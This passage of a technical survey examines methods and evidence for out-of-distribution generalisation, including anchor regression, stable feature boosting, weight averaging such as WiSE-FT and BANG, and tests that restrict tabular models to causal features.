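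A much larger study, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), used data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure, kidney failure and two related blood measurements. Vasopressor drugs should raise blood pressure in any hospital, but they are also correlated with death because doctors give them to very ill patients, and this correlation can change with a hospital's treatment policy. Anchor regression and a version based on decision trees improved OOD performance, especially on the databases least like the training data, which included one of children and one of patients with suspected infections. The theory predicts this pattern for linear models, but its guarantee does not extend to the trees. The study also found that refitting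 the model worked better once some data from the target hospital was available, and that with enough such data the other hospitals' records added nothing.

Anchor regression does not settle the earlier example with V and S, because it handles shifts that add a constant to a variable, and in that example a coefficient changed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues left changes in coefficients to future work.

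### Recalibrating spurious features without labels

Anchor regression fixes its weights before anyone sees the test environment. If we knew the value of a at test, the best predictor in the example with V and S would be

(V + aS)/(1 + a²), with an error of 1/(1 + a²).

At a = −1, refitted weights give an error of 0.5, the same as in training, while the old weights give 3.5. The reversed feature is as informative as before, so the whole increase in error comes from keeping its old weight. People who defend ERM's features believe this situation is typical. We can find a without test labels, because in this model it equals the covariance of V and S, which are both observed in unlabelled data.

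Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, developed a method for classifiers that works on the same principle, called stable feature boosting (SFB). It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on invariant features and calibrate it, so that predictions made with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time.
2. Use it to assign provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, to unlabelled test examples.
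3. Train a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the spurious features.
4. Correct the second classifier for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine the two classifiers by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the base rate.

For two labels, 0 and 1, the correction in the fourth step is

P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where U stands for the spurious features, Ŷ is the pseudo-label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of correct pseudo-labels in each class. The calibrated classifier's own confidence is enough to estimate these shares.

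ColoredMNIST shows why the correction matters. In the test environment, a red digit has the label 1 only 10% of the time. The shape classifier is 75% confident in each prediction, so a pseudo-label drawn with that probability is right with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among red digits, the share of pseudo-labels equal to 1 is therefore 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40. Applying the formula gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, the true value. With the correction, the method follows the reversed colour and reaches 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the shape classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels. Without it, the method would treat colour as weak evidence and follow the shape whenever the two disagreed, so its accuracy would also be 75%.

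The method assumes that within an environment, once we know the label, the invariant features give no further information about the spurious ones (conditional independence). Eastwood, Singh and colleagues proved that, if this holds and the invariant features are at least slightly informative about the label, SFB approaches the best possible classifier for the test environment as the amount of unlabelled data grows. They also showed that this result can fail without the assumption. Suppose the invariant and spurious features are two independent coin flips. In one world the label is 1 when both are heads, and in the other it is 1 when the first is heads and the second is tails. The unlabelled data and the relation between the first coin and the label are the same in both worlds, but heads on the second coin makes label 1 more likely in the first world and impossible in the second.

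The table gives test accuracies. In the second synthetic dataset, the invariant feature directly influences the spurious one, which breaks the premise.

| Test | ERM | IRM | SFB before adapting | SFB after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, premise holds | 9.9% | 74.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Synthetic data, premise broken | 11.6% | 69.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| PACS, average over four styles | 78.0% | 78.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

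On ColoredMNIST, SFB reached 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled images from the test environment. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues suggest that the good result where the premise was violated may be due to the violation being weak in the test environment. On PACS, adapting improved accuracy by two to three points on every image style, although another method did better on art. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, all the methods performed about the same once properly tuned.

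SFB needs a batch of unlabelled data from each new environment and, above all, a classifier that is invariant and calibrated. The experiments used IRM's penalty to train that classifier, so the method has the same difficulties as IRM on photographs. If the first classifier already relies on the background, the second learns to do the same from its pseudo-labels.

### Measuring what a model relies on

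A model's accuracy is not enough to tell which features it uses. At a = 0.38, the predictors V and (V + S)/2 have the same test error, but only the second uses S. Raising S by one unit raises its prediction by half a unit.

A drop in accuracy can also have more than one cause. The Waterbirds results of Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar background can lower accuracy as much as a misleading one. A model can rely heavily on the background and still show no drop if the correlation between background and label has not changed.

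To measure how much a model relies on a feature, one has to change that feature, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. With the cow pictures, one could cut out each animal, paste it onto a pasture and onto a beach, and count how often the predicted label changes. Swapping grass for sand always changes the label if the model uses only the background, and never does if it uses only the animal's shape. Both results hold regardless of the model's accuracy on any particular test set.

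Pasting an animal from a pasture onto a beach leaves visible edges and mismatched lighting, and the new background may be unfamiliar. Pasting the same animal onto a different pasture controls for both problems. The effect of the type of background is then how much more the model's output changes with the beach than with the new pasture.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a way to avoid pasting. The method searches an ImageNet classifier for spurious features, then collects real photographs that contain such a feature but not the object. If a classifier labels an empty pasture "cow", the pasture alone is enough to produce that label. This test does not show how much the pasture matters when a cow is also present, so it complements the swap but does not replace it.

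Retraining without a feature produces a new model that can recover much of the lost information from correlated features. The change in accuracy therefore measures how much the feature adds beyond what the other features provide, not how much the original model used it.

Whether relying on a feature does harm also depends on the environment. The predictor (V + S)/2 relies on S equally in every environment, but compared with using V alone, it halves the error at a = 1 and more than triples it at a = −1. An experiment on harm therefore needs both an intervention, to show that the model uses the feature, and a measurement of accuracy in a new environment, to show how much harm that use does.

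### Experimental designs

Five kinds of experiment could distinguish between the accounts. One plots out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for many models. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, a benchmark in which the spurious correlations reverse does not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. A strong positive relation therefore suggests that the benchmark lacks the kind of shift under which invariant features should help.

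Restricting a model to causal features is hard to do as a clean test, though it looks like the most direct one. Machlanski and colleagues point out that some causes of the label are usually unobserved and some non-causal features are stable. A noisily recorded cause can also be a worse predictor than an accurately recorded effect. Any of these problems could make the causal features perform poorly. Such a result would not contradict the minimax proof, because the experiment would not have met the proof's premises.

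The table shows what each position implies for the five designs. Some entries are inferences from the arguments, because supporters do not always commit to a prediction. The predictions for invariant features concern large shifts or worst-case performance.

| Design | If models should use only invariant features | If many different spurious features help | If ERM's features are good but badly weighted | Main confound |
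|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the number of spurious features | Adding them raises the worst-case error | OOD accuracy rises with the number, unless they fail together | Adding them does no harm once the weights suit the test environment | Averaging more models also reduces random error, even if reliance stays the same |
| Reverse a correlation | Models that use it do worse than an invariant predictor | The loss is small if the other correlations hold | Accuracy falls, but new weights restore it | An artificial reversal may be more extreme than real shifts |
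| Restrict the inputs to causal features | ID accuracy falls, but OOD accuracy is higher | Both ID and OOD accuracy usually fall | The restriction discards information that better weights could use | Unobserved causes or wrongly classified features can make the chosen set unstable |
| Retrain the last layer | A gap remains if ERM did not learn the invariant features | An ensemble gains less than a single model | Most of the lost accuracy returns | The new data reveal which correlation fails, and pretraining may have supplied the features |
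| Compare many models | The models with the highest ID accuracy are not the best OOD | Models that use more features do better on both measures | ID and OOD accuracy rise together until someone changes the weights | The result depends on which models and which shift the researchers choose |

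## Tests with ensembles and averaged models

If several models rely on different spurious features, and those features fail independently, combining the models should reduce the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. Two common methods are output ensembles, which run every model on the input and average their outputs, and weight averaging, which averages the models' parameters to produce a single network. That network takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

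Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that ensembles and averaged models work because they rely on more spurious features and less on each one. They proved that if each spurious correlation fails independently, an output ensemble of two equally good models that share no features has a higher expected OOD accuracy than either model. They then looked for the same effect in a large pretrained network and in synthetic images.

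### WiSE-FT

The pretrained network was CLIP, which can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot) by choosing the class name that makes the best-fitting caption. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on several shifted versions of it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a method called WiSE-FT to avoid this trade-off. It mixes the zero-shot parameters θ₀ with the fine-tuned parameters θ₁:

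θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁.

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the test distribution. The table gives the paper's accuracies for ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models.

| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Same distribution as the fine-tuning data | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | A re-creation of the ImageNet test set | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
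| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in cluttered scenes and unusual poses | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% |

The averaged model beats both of the others on all six test sets. Choosing one of those two at random for each image would give only about 56% accuracy on the shifted sets, so WiSE-FT does better than the average of their accuracies.

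Averaging two networks' parameters in every layer usually produces an inaccurate network, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. If the two networks started from different random weights, their average does no better than guessing. WiSE-FT works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned parameters.

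The averaged model is not always the best of the three. With a larger model called BASIC-L and α = 0.5, it got 83.4% on the five shifted sets, slightly below the zero-shot model's 84.1%. On YTBB-Robust, which tests whether predictions hold up across video frames, it got 89.7%, compared with 95.8% for the zero-shot model. On the camera-trap dataset iWildCam, however, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's OOD macro F1 score from 39.9 to 46.1, even though the zero-shot model scored only 15.5.

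To explain these gains, Wortsman and colleagues studied the case where only the last layer is fine-tuned, which makes weight averaging and output ensembling identical. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models made different mistakes, and each tended to be more confident on the data that suited it. Measured by the gap between a model's two highest outputs, the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident under distribution shift. When the two disagreed, the zero-shot answer prevailed more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. This would explain how the average can give the better of the two answers, but not how it can be right when both models are wrong.

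*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models that solve mathematics problems. Early in fine-tuning, such a model gives more varied answers, and later its first answer is more often right. Averaging early and late parameters kept both advantages. The variety is among answers to the same problem, so this does not test whether averaging diversifies spurious features.

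### Images that only the averaged model gets right

Lin and colleagues sorted the images in each test set into eight groups, according to whether the zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged models classified them correctly. They were surprised by the size of the group they call FalseFalseTrue, where both original models are wrong and the averaged model is right.

They illustrate how this can happen with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

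| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model puts the right answer second. Because their first choices differ, the right answer has the highest average.

Some corrections could be accidents, since averaging the parameters of a non-linear network changes its outputs in unpredictable ways. Lin and colleagues estimate the number of accidents from the opposite group, where both original models are right and the averaged model is wrong. This group contained about 0.5% of the images in every test set. They subtract it:

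corrected share = share(wrong, wrong, right) − share(right, right, wrong).

The corrected share was still substantial on all five shifted sets. It was larger than the averaged model's advantage over the better original model on both ImageNet-R (1.1 points) and ImageNet-A (2.4 points). The averaged model must therefore have misclassified some images that the better original model got right. Lin and colleagues found that when exactly one original model was right, the averaged model sometimes gave the wrong model's answer.

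The correction for chance is rough, because it assumes that accidental corrections and accidental mistakes are equally common. When both models are right, the decision is often not close, so a small disturbance will rarely change it. If many of the shared errors are near misses, accidental corrections will be more common than accidental mistakes, and the subtraction will be too small.

Even a perfect count would not show that spurious features are responsible, because the arithmetic in the dog example requires only that the two models make different mistakes. Differences in their training data or random differences between training runs could also cause them to do so.

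The evidence that the two CLIP models use different features is a single figure of heat maps. Lin and colleagues made the maps with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. They interpret the maps as showing that the two original models rely on different features and that the averaged model uses a wider range. But the maps do not separate invariant from spurious features. A highlight on a dog's back, for example, could mean that the model uses the shape of the back or the colour of the fur. Lin and colleagues also did not measure how much the highlighted regions overlap across a test set. They cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different features when they start from different weights.

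### MultiColorMNIST and SingleColorMNIST

A synthetic dataset lets researchers control the spurious features. For MultiColorMNIST, Lin and colleagues combined each handwritten digit with 32 coloured patches. The labels are the ten digits. In training, the colour of every patch is perfectly correlated with the label. For example, the first patch might always be white and the second always yellow when the digit is a 5. At test, each patch independently keeps its usual colour with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes one of the ten colours at random.

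SingleColorMNIST is the same except that all 32 patches in an image are identical. They amount to one spurious feature because their correlations always fail together, rather than independently as in the first dataset.

On each dataset, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of small two-layer networks that differed only in their random initial weights, then averaged each pair's outputs. The table gives mean test accuracies over 20 repetitions.

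| p | Multi: model 1 | Multi: model 2 | Multi: ensemble | Single: model 1 | Single: model 2 | Single: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 99.91% | 99.89% | 99.99% | 72.93% | 72.99% | 72.93% |
| 0.50 | 95.84% | 96.06% | 98.13% | 54.89% | 54.99% | 54.88% |
| 0.70 | 71.05% | 71.77% | 78.64% | 37.39% | 37.55% | 37.39% |
| 0.80 | 48.57% | 49.26% | 55.25% | 27.86% | 28.06% | 27.87% |
| 0.90 | 26.01% | 26.63% | 29.28% | 19.28% | 19.50% | 19.29% |

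At p = 0.70, the ensemble gains about seven points when the patches fail independently and nothing when they fail together. Adding networks keeps raising accuracy on MultiColorMNIST, though by less each time. In a separate run at the same p, accuracy was 71.66% with one network, 78.88% with two, 84.39% with four and 86.76% with sixteen. On SingleColorMNIST, accuracy stayed at about 37% for any number of networks.

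The single networks also did much better on MultiColorMNIST than on SingleColorMNIST, because each already used several patches. To see which ones, Lin and colleagues painted one patch black at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The two networks depended on different sets of patches, and the ensemble depended on more patches than either. This test is much stronger evidence than the heat maps because it changes the features directly, although it would have been better to use a familiar colour instead of black.

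These results support the claim that relying on diverse spurious features is better than relying on a few. Lin and colleagues tested only ordinary networks and output ensembles, with no invariant-learning baseline, so the results do not show that diverse spurious features are better than invariant ones. They did not test weight averaging here, because they had no suitable pretrained model for these images.

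The missing baseline matters because a network that ignored the patches should beat even the ensemble of sixteen at p = 0.70. The digit, which is the invariant feature, determines the label, and small networks usually classify MNIST digits with over 95% accuracy. The trained networks seem to have made little use of the digit. On SingleColorMNIST, a rule that used only colour would be right with probability 1 − 0.9p, and the networks' accuracies are within about half a percentage point of that at every p tested.

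IRM could not have identified the digit as the invariant feature from this training data, because the data comes from a single environment. A fair comparison would need at least one more environment, in which colour predicts the label less reliably. A simpler check would be to train a network on the digits without the patches and measure how much more accurate it is than the ensemble.

A single network could in principle diversify too, by learning a rule that gives every patch one vote. At p = 0.70, each patch has its usual colour 37% of the time and each of the nine other colours 7% of the time. The voting rule would be right over 98% of the time without using the digit. Ordinary training did not push the network towards this rule, because a few patches were enough to classify every training image.

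### Averaging weights or averaging outputs

Researchers have often found that averaging the weights of several models gives higher OOD accuracy than ensembling their outputs. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation in their Proposition 3. In their mathematical model, a network has two parts. The first assigns a 1 to each feature the network uses and a 0 to each feature it ignores. The second gives each feature in use a weight of 1. A feature's influence on the output is the product of its two numbers.

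We can combine two such networks by adding instead of averaging, because dividing everything by the same constant would not change which label wins. If only one network uses a feature, weight averaging gives that feature 1 + 0 in each part, so its influence is 1 × 1 = 1. If both use it, it gets 1 + 1 in each part, so its influence is 2 × 2 = 4. An output ensemble multiplies within each network before adding, so the influence is 1 if one network uses the feature and 2 if both do. Weight averaging therefore gives shared features four times the influence of unshared ones, while output ensembling gives them twice as much.

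Whether this helps depends on which features the networks share. Let each network use n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, and let n_vo and n_so be the numbers they have in common. With many features, OOD accuracy rises with a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the total influence of the features that reliably indicate the right label, with each spurious feature counted at 1 − p. The noise is the square root of the summed squared influences of the spurious features. This gives:

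output ensemble: 2[(1 − p)n_s + n_v] / √(2n_s + 2n_so),

weight averaging: 2[(1 − p)(n_s + n_so) + n_v + n_vo] / √(2n_s + 14n_so).

Dividing the second ratio by the first shows that weight averaging is better when

1 + [(1 − p)n_so + n_vo] / [(1 − p)n_s + n_v] > √[(n_s + 7n_so) / (n_s + n_so)].

The left side is the factor by which the signal grows, and the right side is the factor by which the noise grows. If the networks share no spurious features, the right side is 1, so one shared invariant feature is enough to make weight averaging better. If they share some spurious features but no invariant ones, the output ensemble is better.

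For example, suppose each network uses 10 invariant and 20 spurious features, the networks share two spurious features, and p is 0.9. Weight averaging is better only if the networks also share at least three invariant features. Lin and colleagues give a simpler condition, (n_vo/n_v)/(n_so/n_s) > 3(1 − p)n_s/n_v, but it does not follow from their formulas. In this example, the simpler condition would favour weight averaging with only one shared invariant feature.

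The formulas are also unreliable for small numbers of features. When each network has two invariant and three spurious features, and the networks share one of each, the condition above favours the output ensemble at p = 0.9, but an exact count in the proofs of Lin and colleagues gives 94.8% for weight averaging and 94.6% for the output ensemble.

The explanation requires that networks share a larger fraction of their invariant features than of their spurious ones. Lin and colleagues think this is likely, because there are few invariant features and many spurious ones to learn, but they describe it as a conjecture. As an initial test, they combined zero-shot CLIP with the version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Weight averaging beat the output ensemble on the shifted ImageNet sets, where both models should have learned the invariant features. It had no advantage on scenes, car models, textures and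 food, which ImageNet training should teach little about. The results fit the theory, but these tasks differ from ImageNet in many other ways, and nobody measured which features the models shared.

A real network is also not a product of two lists of numbers, but Lin and colleagues show that the comparison still applies approximately to a two-layer network near its pretrained weights. The two methods give the same output to first order in the changes made by fine-tuning. They differ in the term that multiplies the changes in one layer by the changes in the other, so the difference should be small if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

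### Overconfidence and BANG

Averaging works poorly if one model's outputs are much larger than the other's. In the dog example, tripling the outputs of the model that uses fur gives totals of 1.6 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 1.8 for camel, so the ensemble repeats that model's mistake.

Lin and colleagues found a similar imbalance in WiSE-FT. The zero-shot model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but the fine-tuned model was overconfident, especially under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's confidence averaged above 70%, but its accuracy was 37%. This seems to conflict with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that the zero-shot model is more confident than the fine-tuned one on shifted data. But Wortsman and colleagues compared raw outputs after fine-tuning only the last layer, while Lin and colleagues compared probabilities after fine-tuning the whole network.

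Their remedy, balanced averaging (BANG), adds label smoothing, Mixup or both to the fine-tuning and then averages the weights as before. Both are standard techniques that discourage overconfidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to something like 80% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Fine-tuning method | Shifted sets, before averaging | Shifted sets, after averaging | ImageNet, after averaging |
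|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (WiSE-FT) | 53.8% | 63.0% | 81.7% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% | 82.1% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% | 81.5% |
| Both | 56.6% | 64.9% | 81.6% |

BANG with both techniques beat WiSE-FT by an average of 1.9 points on the five shifted sets. Much of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.2%. The gains on the other four sets were between 0.3 and 1.6 points.

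Mixup also improves the fine-tuned model before any averaging, so the gain might be unrelated to confidence. To check, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and reduced its scale when averaging. Rescaling only the last layer left accuracy at 63.0%, but rescaling the whole network raised it to 64.1%, which they describe as nearly matching BANG.

This control is weaker than it looks, because reducing the share of the fine-tuned network in the average is the same as running WiSE-FT with a smaller α, and Lin and colleagues chose the best α separately for each shifted test set. Choosing the best α for each shifted set in hindsight from the original WiSE-FT results already gives almost the same gain, with a mean of 63.9%. A smaller α would help if the fine-tuned model were overconfident, but also if it were less accurate on those images. A smaller α also lowers ImageNet accuracy,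 from 81.7% at α = 0.5 to 78.9% at α = 0.3, a drop that BANG avoids.

Other evidence makes it less likely that BANG's gain comes only from a better fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with many combinations of learning rate, schedule and training length, and averaged each result with the zero-shot model. The averaged model's accuracy followed a curve as the fine-tuned model improved, and BANG was above that curve. Random flips, rotations and colour changes during fine-tuning did not reduce overconfidence, and the averaged models reached only 63.1% to 63.4% accuracy. BANG's averaged model also kept more of the zero-shot model's correct answers on images that the fine-tuned model got wrong. It did so on 13.4% of the shifted test images, compared with 10.6% for WiSE-FT.

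### Rival explanations

Averaging could improve OOD accuracy without diversifying spurious features. One alternative is that it cancels random differences between training runs. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) develops this idea for weight averaging and proposes a method, DiWA, that averages the weights of independently trained models. For M models, the expected squared error is roughly

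bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M + a locality term.

The bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much one model's output changes between runs, and the covariance measures how far the models' outputs vary together. The locality term is small when the models' weights are close together. Averaging more models reduces the variance term but not the bias.

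The DiWA analysis links bias to correlation shift, where the relation between features and labels changes, and variance to diversity shift, where the test data contain unfamiliar kinds of input. Averaging reduces variance, so it should help mainly with unfamiliar inputs. Lin and colleagues object that the analysis covers only part of the error and does not explain why weight averaging and output ensembling differ. Their own theory assumes unlimited data, which rules out differences between models caused by noise in a finite sample.

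The two accounts overlap. In the experiment with 32 patches, the networks differ because random initial weights led them to rely on different patches. This difference is both variance between training runs and spurious feature diversity. The shift in MultiColorMNIST does not separate the accounts either, because it breaks correlations and also creates unfamiliar inputs. The patches always agree in training but often disagree at test. A clearer test would include disagreeing patches in the training data and then change only how often each patch matches the label.

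*SWAD* (2021) attributes the benefit of weight averaging to flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely increase the loss. On this account, a shift in the data also shifts the loss surface, so a solution in the middle of a wide flat region is more likely to keep a low loss. The SWAD method, which seeks flatter minima than ordinary weight averaging, outperformed existing methods on five domain-generalisation benchmarks. The paper also reports that techniques that improve ID accuracy without seeking flatness, including Mixup, do not guarantee better OOD accuracy.

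Flatness cannot explain the gains on MultiColorMNIST, because an output ensemble leaves each network's parameters unchanged and so moves none of them to a flatter minimum. It could still contribute to WiSE-FT's gains, because WiSE-FT averages the parameters themselves. Lin and colleagues repeat two objections from the DiWA work, that SWAD's theoretical bound on the error is uncontrolled and that flatness does not account for many of the experimental results. Neither objection rules out flatness as one cause among several.

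The most direct challenge to the value of ensembles comes from Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They found that an ensemble's OOD accuracy depends strongly on its ID accuracy, and that a larger single network can achieve the same improvements. In their experiments, ensembles had no effective robustness, which means OOD accuracy beyond what one would expect from a model's ID accuracy. If β(a) is the usual OOD accuracy of models with ID accuracy a, the effective robustness of a model f is

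OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

WiSE-FT does not fit this pattern. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points and accuracy on the shifted sets by 9.2 points compared with the fine-tuned model. But one of the models it averages is zero-shot CLIP, which was trained on much broader data, while the ensembles of Abe and colleagues are meant as alternatives to a single network of similar accuracy. The WiSE-FT result is therefore not evidence that averaging models trained on the same data adds effective robustness.

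The result of Abe and colleagues weakens the case for using ensembles to get diverse features, but it does not refute the argument for diverse features, because a larger network might also use more of them. MultiColorMNIST would be a good dataset for comparing an ensemble with a larger network. Lin and colleagues used networks with 64 hidden units each, so their ensemble of sixteen had 1,024 in total, but they did not train a single network of that size. If such a network also reached about 87% at p = 0.70, and the test with blackened patches showed that it used as many patches as the ensemble, the benefit would come from the number of features rather than the number of models.

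## Tests that restrict models to causal features

If the causes of a label have a stable relation to it and other features don't, a model that uses only the causes should lose less accuracy in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt tested this prediction on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Their tables have named columns, such as age or occupation, so they could look up research on whether each feature influences the label, which they couldn't have done for the pixels of an image.

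Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets with real distribution shifts. In one, a model trained on people from other regions of the United States predicts whether employed adults in New England earn at least $56,000 a year. Other tasks hold out certain schools, people without a high school diploma, or patients with a certain type of insurance.

### Sorting the features

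Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. Their arguably causal features include the causal ones, those where the influence may run both ways, and those with a plausible but uncertain effect on the label. A feature is anti-causal if the label almost certainly influences it and it is hard to argue that it influences the label. The table shows how they sorted the 25 features in the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups.

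| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, sex, marital status, having ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
| Arguably causal (13 more) | Body mass index, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, income, mental health, access to a doctor and others |
| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease, a recent cholesterol check, health insurance |
| Other (2) | State, year of the survey |

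The causal set is deliberately conservative. Obesity is a major risk factor for diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt left it out of this set because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Age, another major risk factor, is not in the dataset for this task. The four causal features are therefore only some of the label's parents, and their relation to diabetes need not be stable.

For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 types of model, or 23 if the task had several usable training environments. These included boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, neural networks, and robust methods such as Group DRO. They tried 50 settings for each type and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. In total, they trained about 42,000 models. They also added the best results from the original TableShift study. Those models presumably used all the features, which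 would give the full feature set a slight advantage.

### Accuracy with each feature set

Models with all the features had the highest ID and OOD accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with the smaller causal set in every task. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

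Restricting models to causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal ones. It was smaller with the causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and that was because the models predicted the most common outcome for every patient.

The size of the advantage varied a lot. On the income task, OOD accuracy ranged from about 60% for always predicting the more common label to about 80% for the best models. On the diabetes task, all the feature sets were within about one percentage point of one another. Since a model can score well on such data by ignoring the rarer label, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, and reached the same conclusions.

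Reddy and colleagues later trained five methods on eight of the tasks with the same feature sets. They averaged the results over five random choices of settings instead of tuning each method. VREx, the last method in the table, penalises differences in loss between the training environments.

| Method | OOD accuracy, causal | OOD accuracy, arguably causal | OOD accuracy, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
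| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network (MLP) | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal features added 6.8 points, while adding the remaining features gained only another 0.3. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. So there is strong evidence against using only the features that are almost certainly causes. The evidence for adding features that are probably not causes is weaker and depends more on careful tuning.

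### Adding effects of the label

Five tasks have anti-causal features. In the unemployment task, they include the number of weeks a person worked in the past year. Models that used only anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction on ID data in any of the five tasks, and did extremely badly on OOD data in two. But adding these features to the causal ones raised OOD accuracy in all five.

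Nastl and Hardt call this astounding. Part of the explanation may be that accuracy measures only the final decision. Suppose one person in eight has diabetes, so the odds are 1 to 7. If high blood pressure triples the odds, someone with high blood pressure has a 30% chance of diabetes, and the best guess is still "no diabetes". A model with only this feature therefore makes the same predictions as one with no features. But if another, independent sign also triples the odds, someone with both has odds of 9 to 7, or a 56% chance, and the best guess becomes "diabetes". The OOD gain also fits the earlier regression example, in which an effect of the label helped because it also responded to hidden causes.

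### Causal methods and causal discovery

Eight of the tasks had at least two training environments with enough data for IRM and similar methods. Nastl and Hardt tried IRM, REx (the family of methods that includes VREx) and three other causally motivated methods on these tasks. None beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of standard models trained on one of the two causal feature sets in three tasks, and the same was true of REx in four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that these methods either found a representation similar to the causal features or predicted badly.

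Another experiment by Reddy and colleagues favours the second explanation in IRM's case. They tuned three methods on five tasks, choosing among 100 combinations of settings by ID accuracy. The table gives OOD accuracies averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | MLP | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.5% | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Diabetes | 83.2% | 82.9% | 43.5% |
| Unemployment | 96.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
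| Food stamps | 82.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Hospital readmission | 61.8% | 57.6% | 50.9% |
| Average | 80.9% | 79.6% | 65.5% |

On income, unemployment and food stamps, IRM's accuracy did not vary between seeds, as would happen if the network always predicted the same label. On diabetes, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 31.9 points. The mean and standard deviation, on both ID and OOD data, are what we would see if two of the five runs labelled everyone healthy and three labelled everyone diabetic. The IRM networks seem to have stopped using the features, a collapse that Huh and Baidya also saw on images. IRM's low average is therefore evidence about how hard IRM is to train, but it is only weak evidence about how well an invariant predictor would do.

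Nastl and Hardt also asked whether algorithms could choose the causal features better than they had. They ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks. In four, it found no set of features whose relation to the label was stable across the training environments. In the voting task, it returned no causes. In the unemployment task, it returned two features, a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the past week. The second is surely an effect of unemployment, so the assumptions behind the method's guarantee probably failed.

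The four rejections suggest that the premises of the causal argument fail on these datasets, but they are not conclusive. The test can reject a set of features because the regression fits poorly, and with over 100,000 examples in some tasks, it can also detect changes too small to matter.

Two classic algorithms, PC and FCI, infer the causal graph by testing which variables are independent once others are known. PC returned causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt consider it an effect. Models restricted to the features these algorithms selected never beat models that used the arguably causal features.

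### Checking for sorting mistakes

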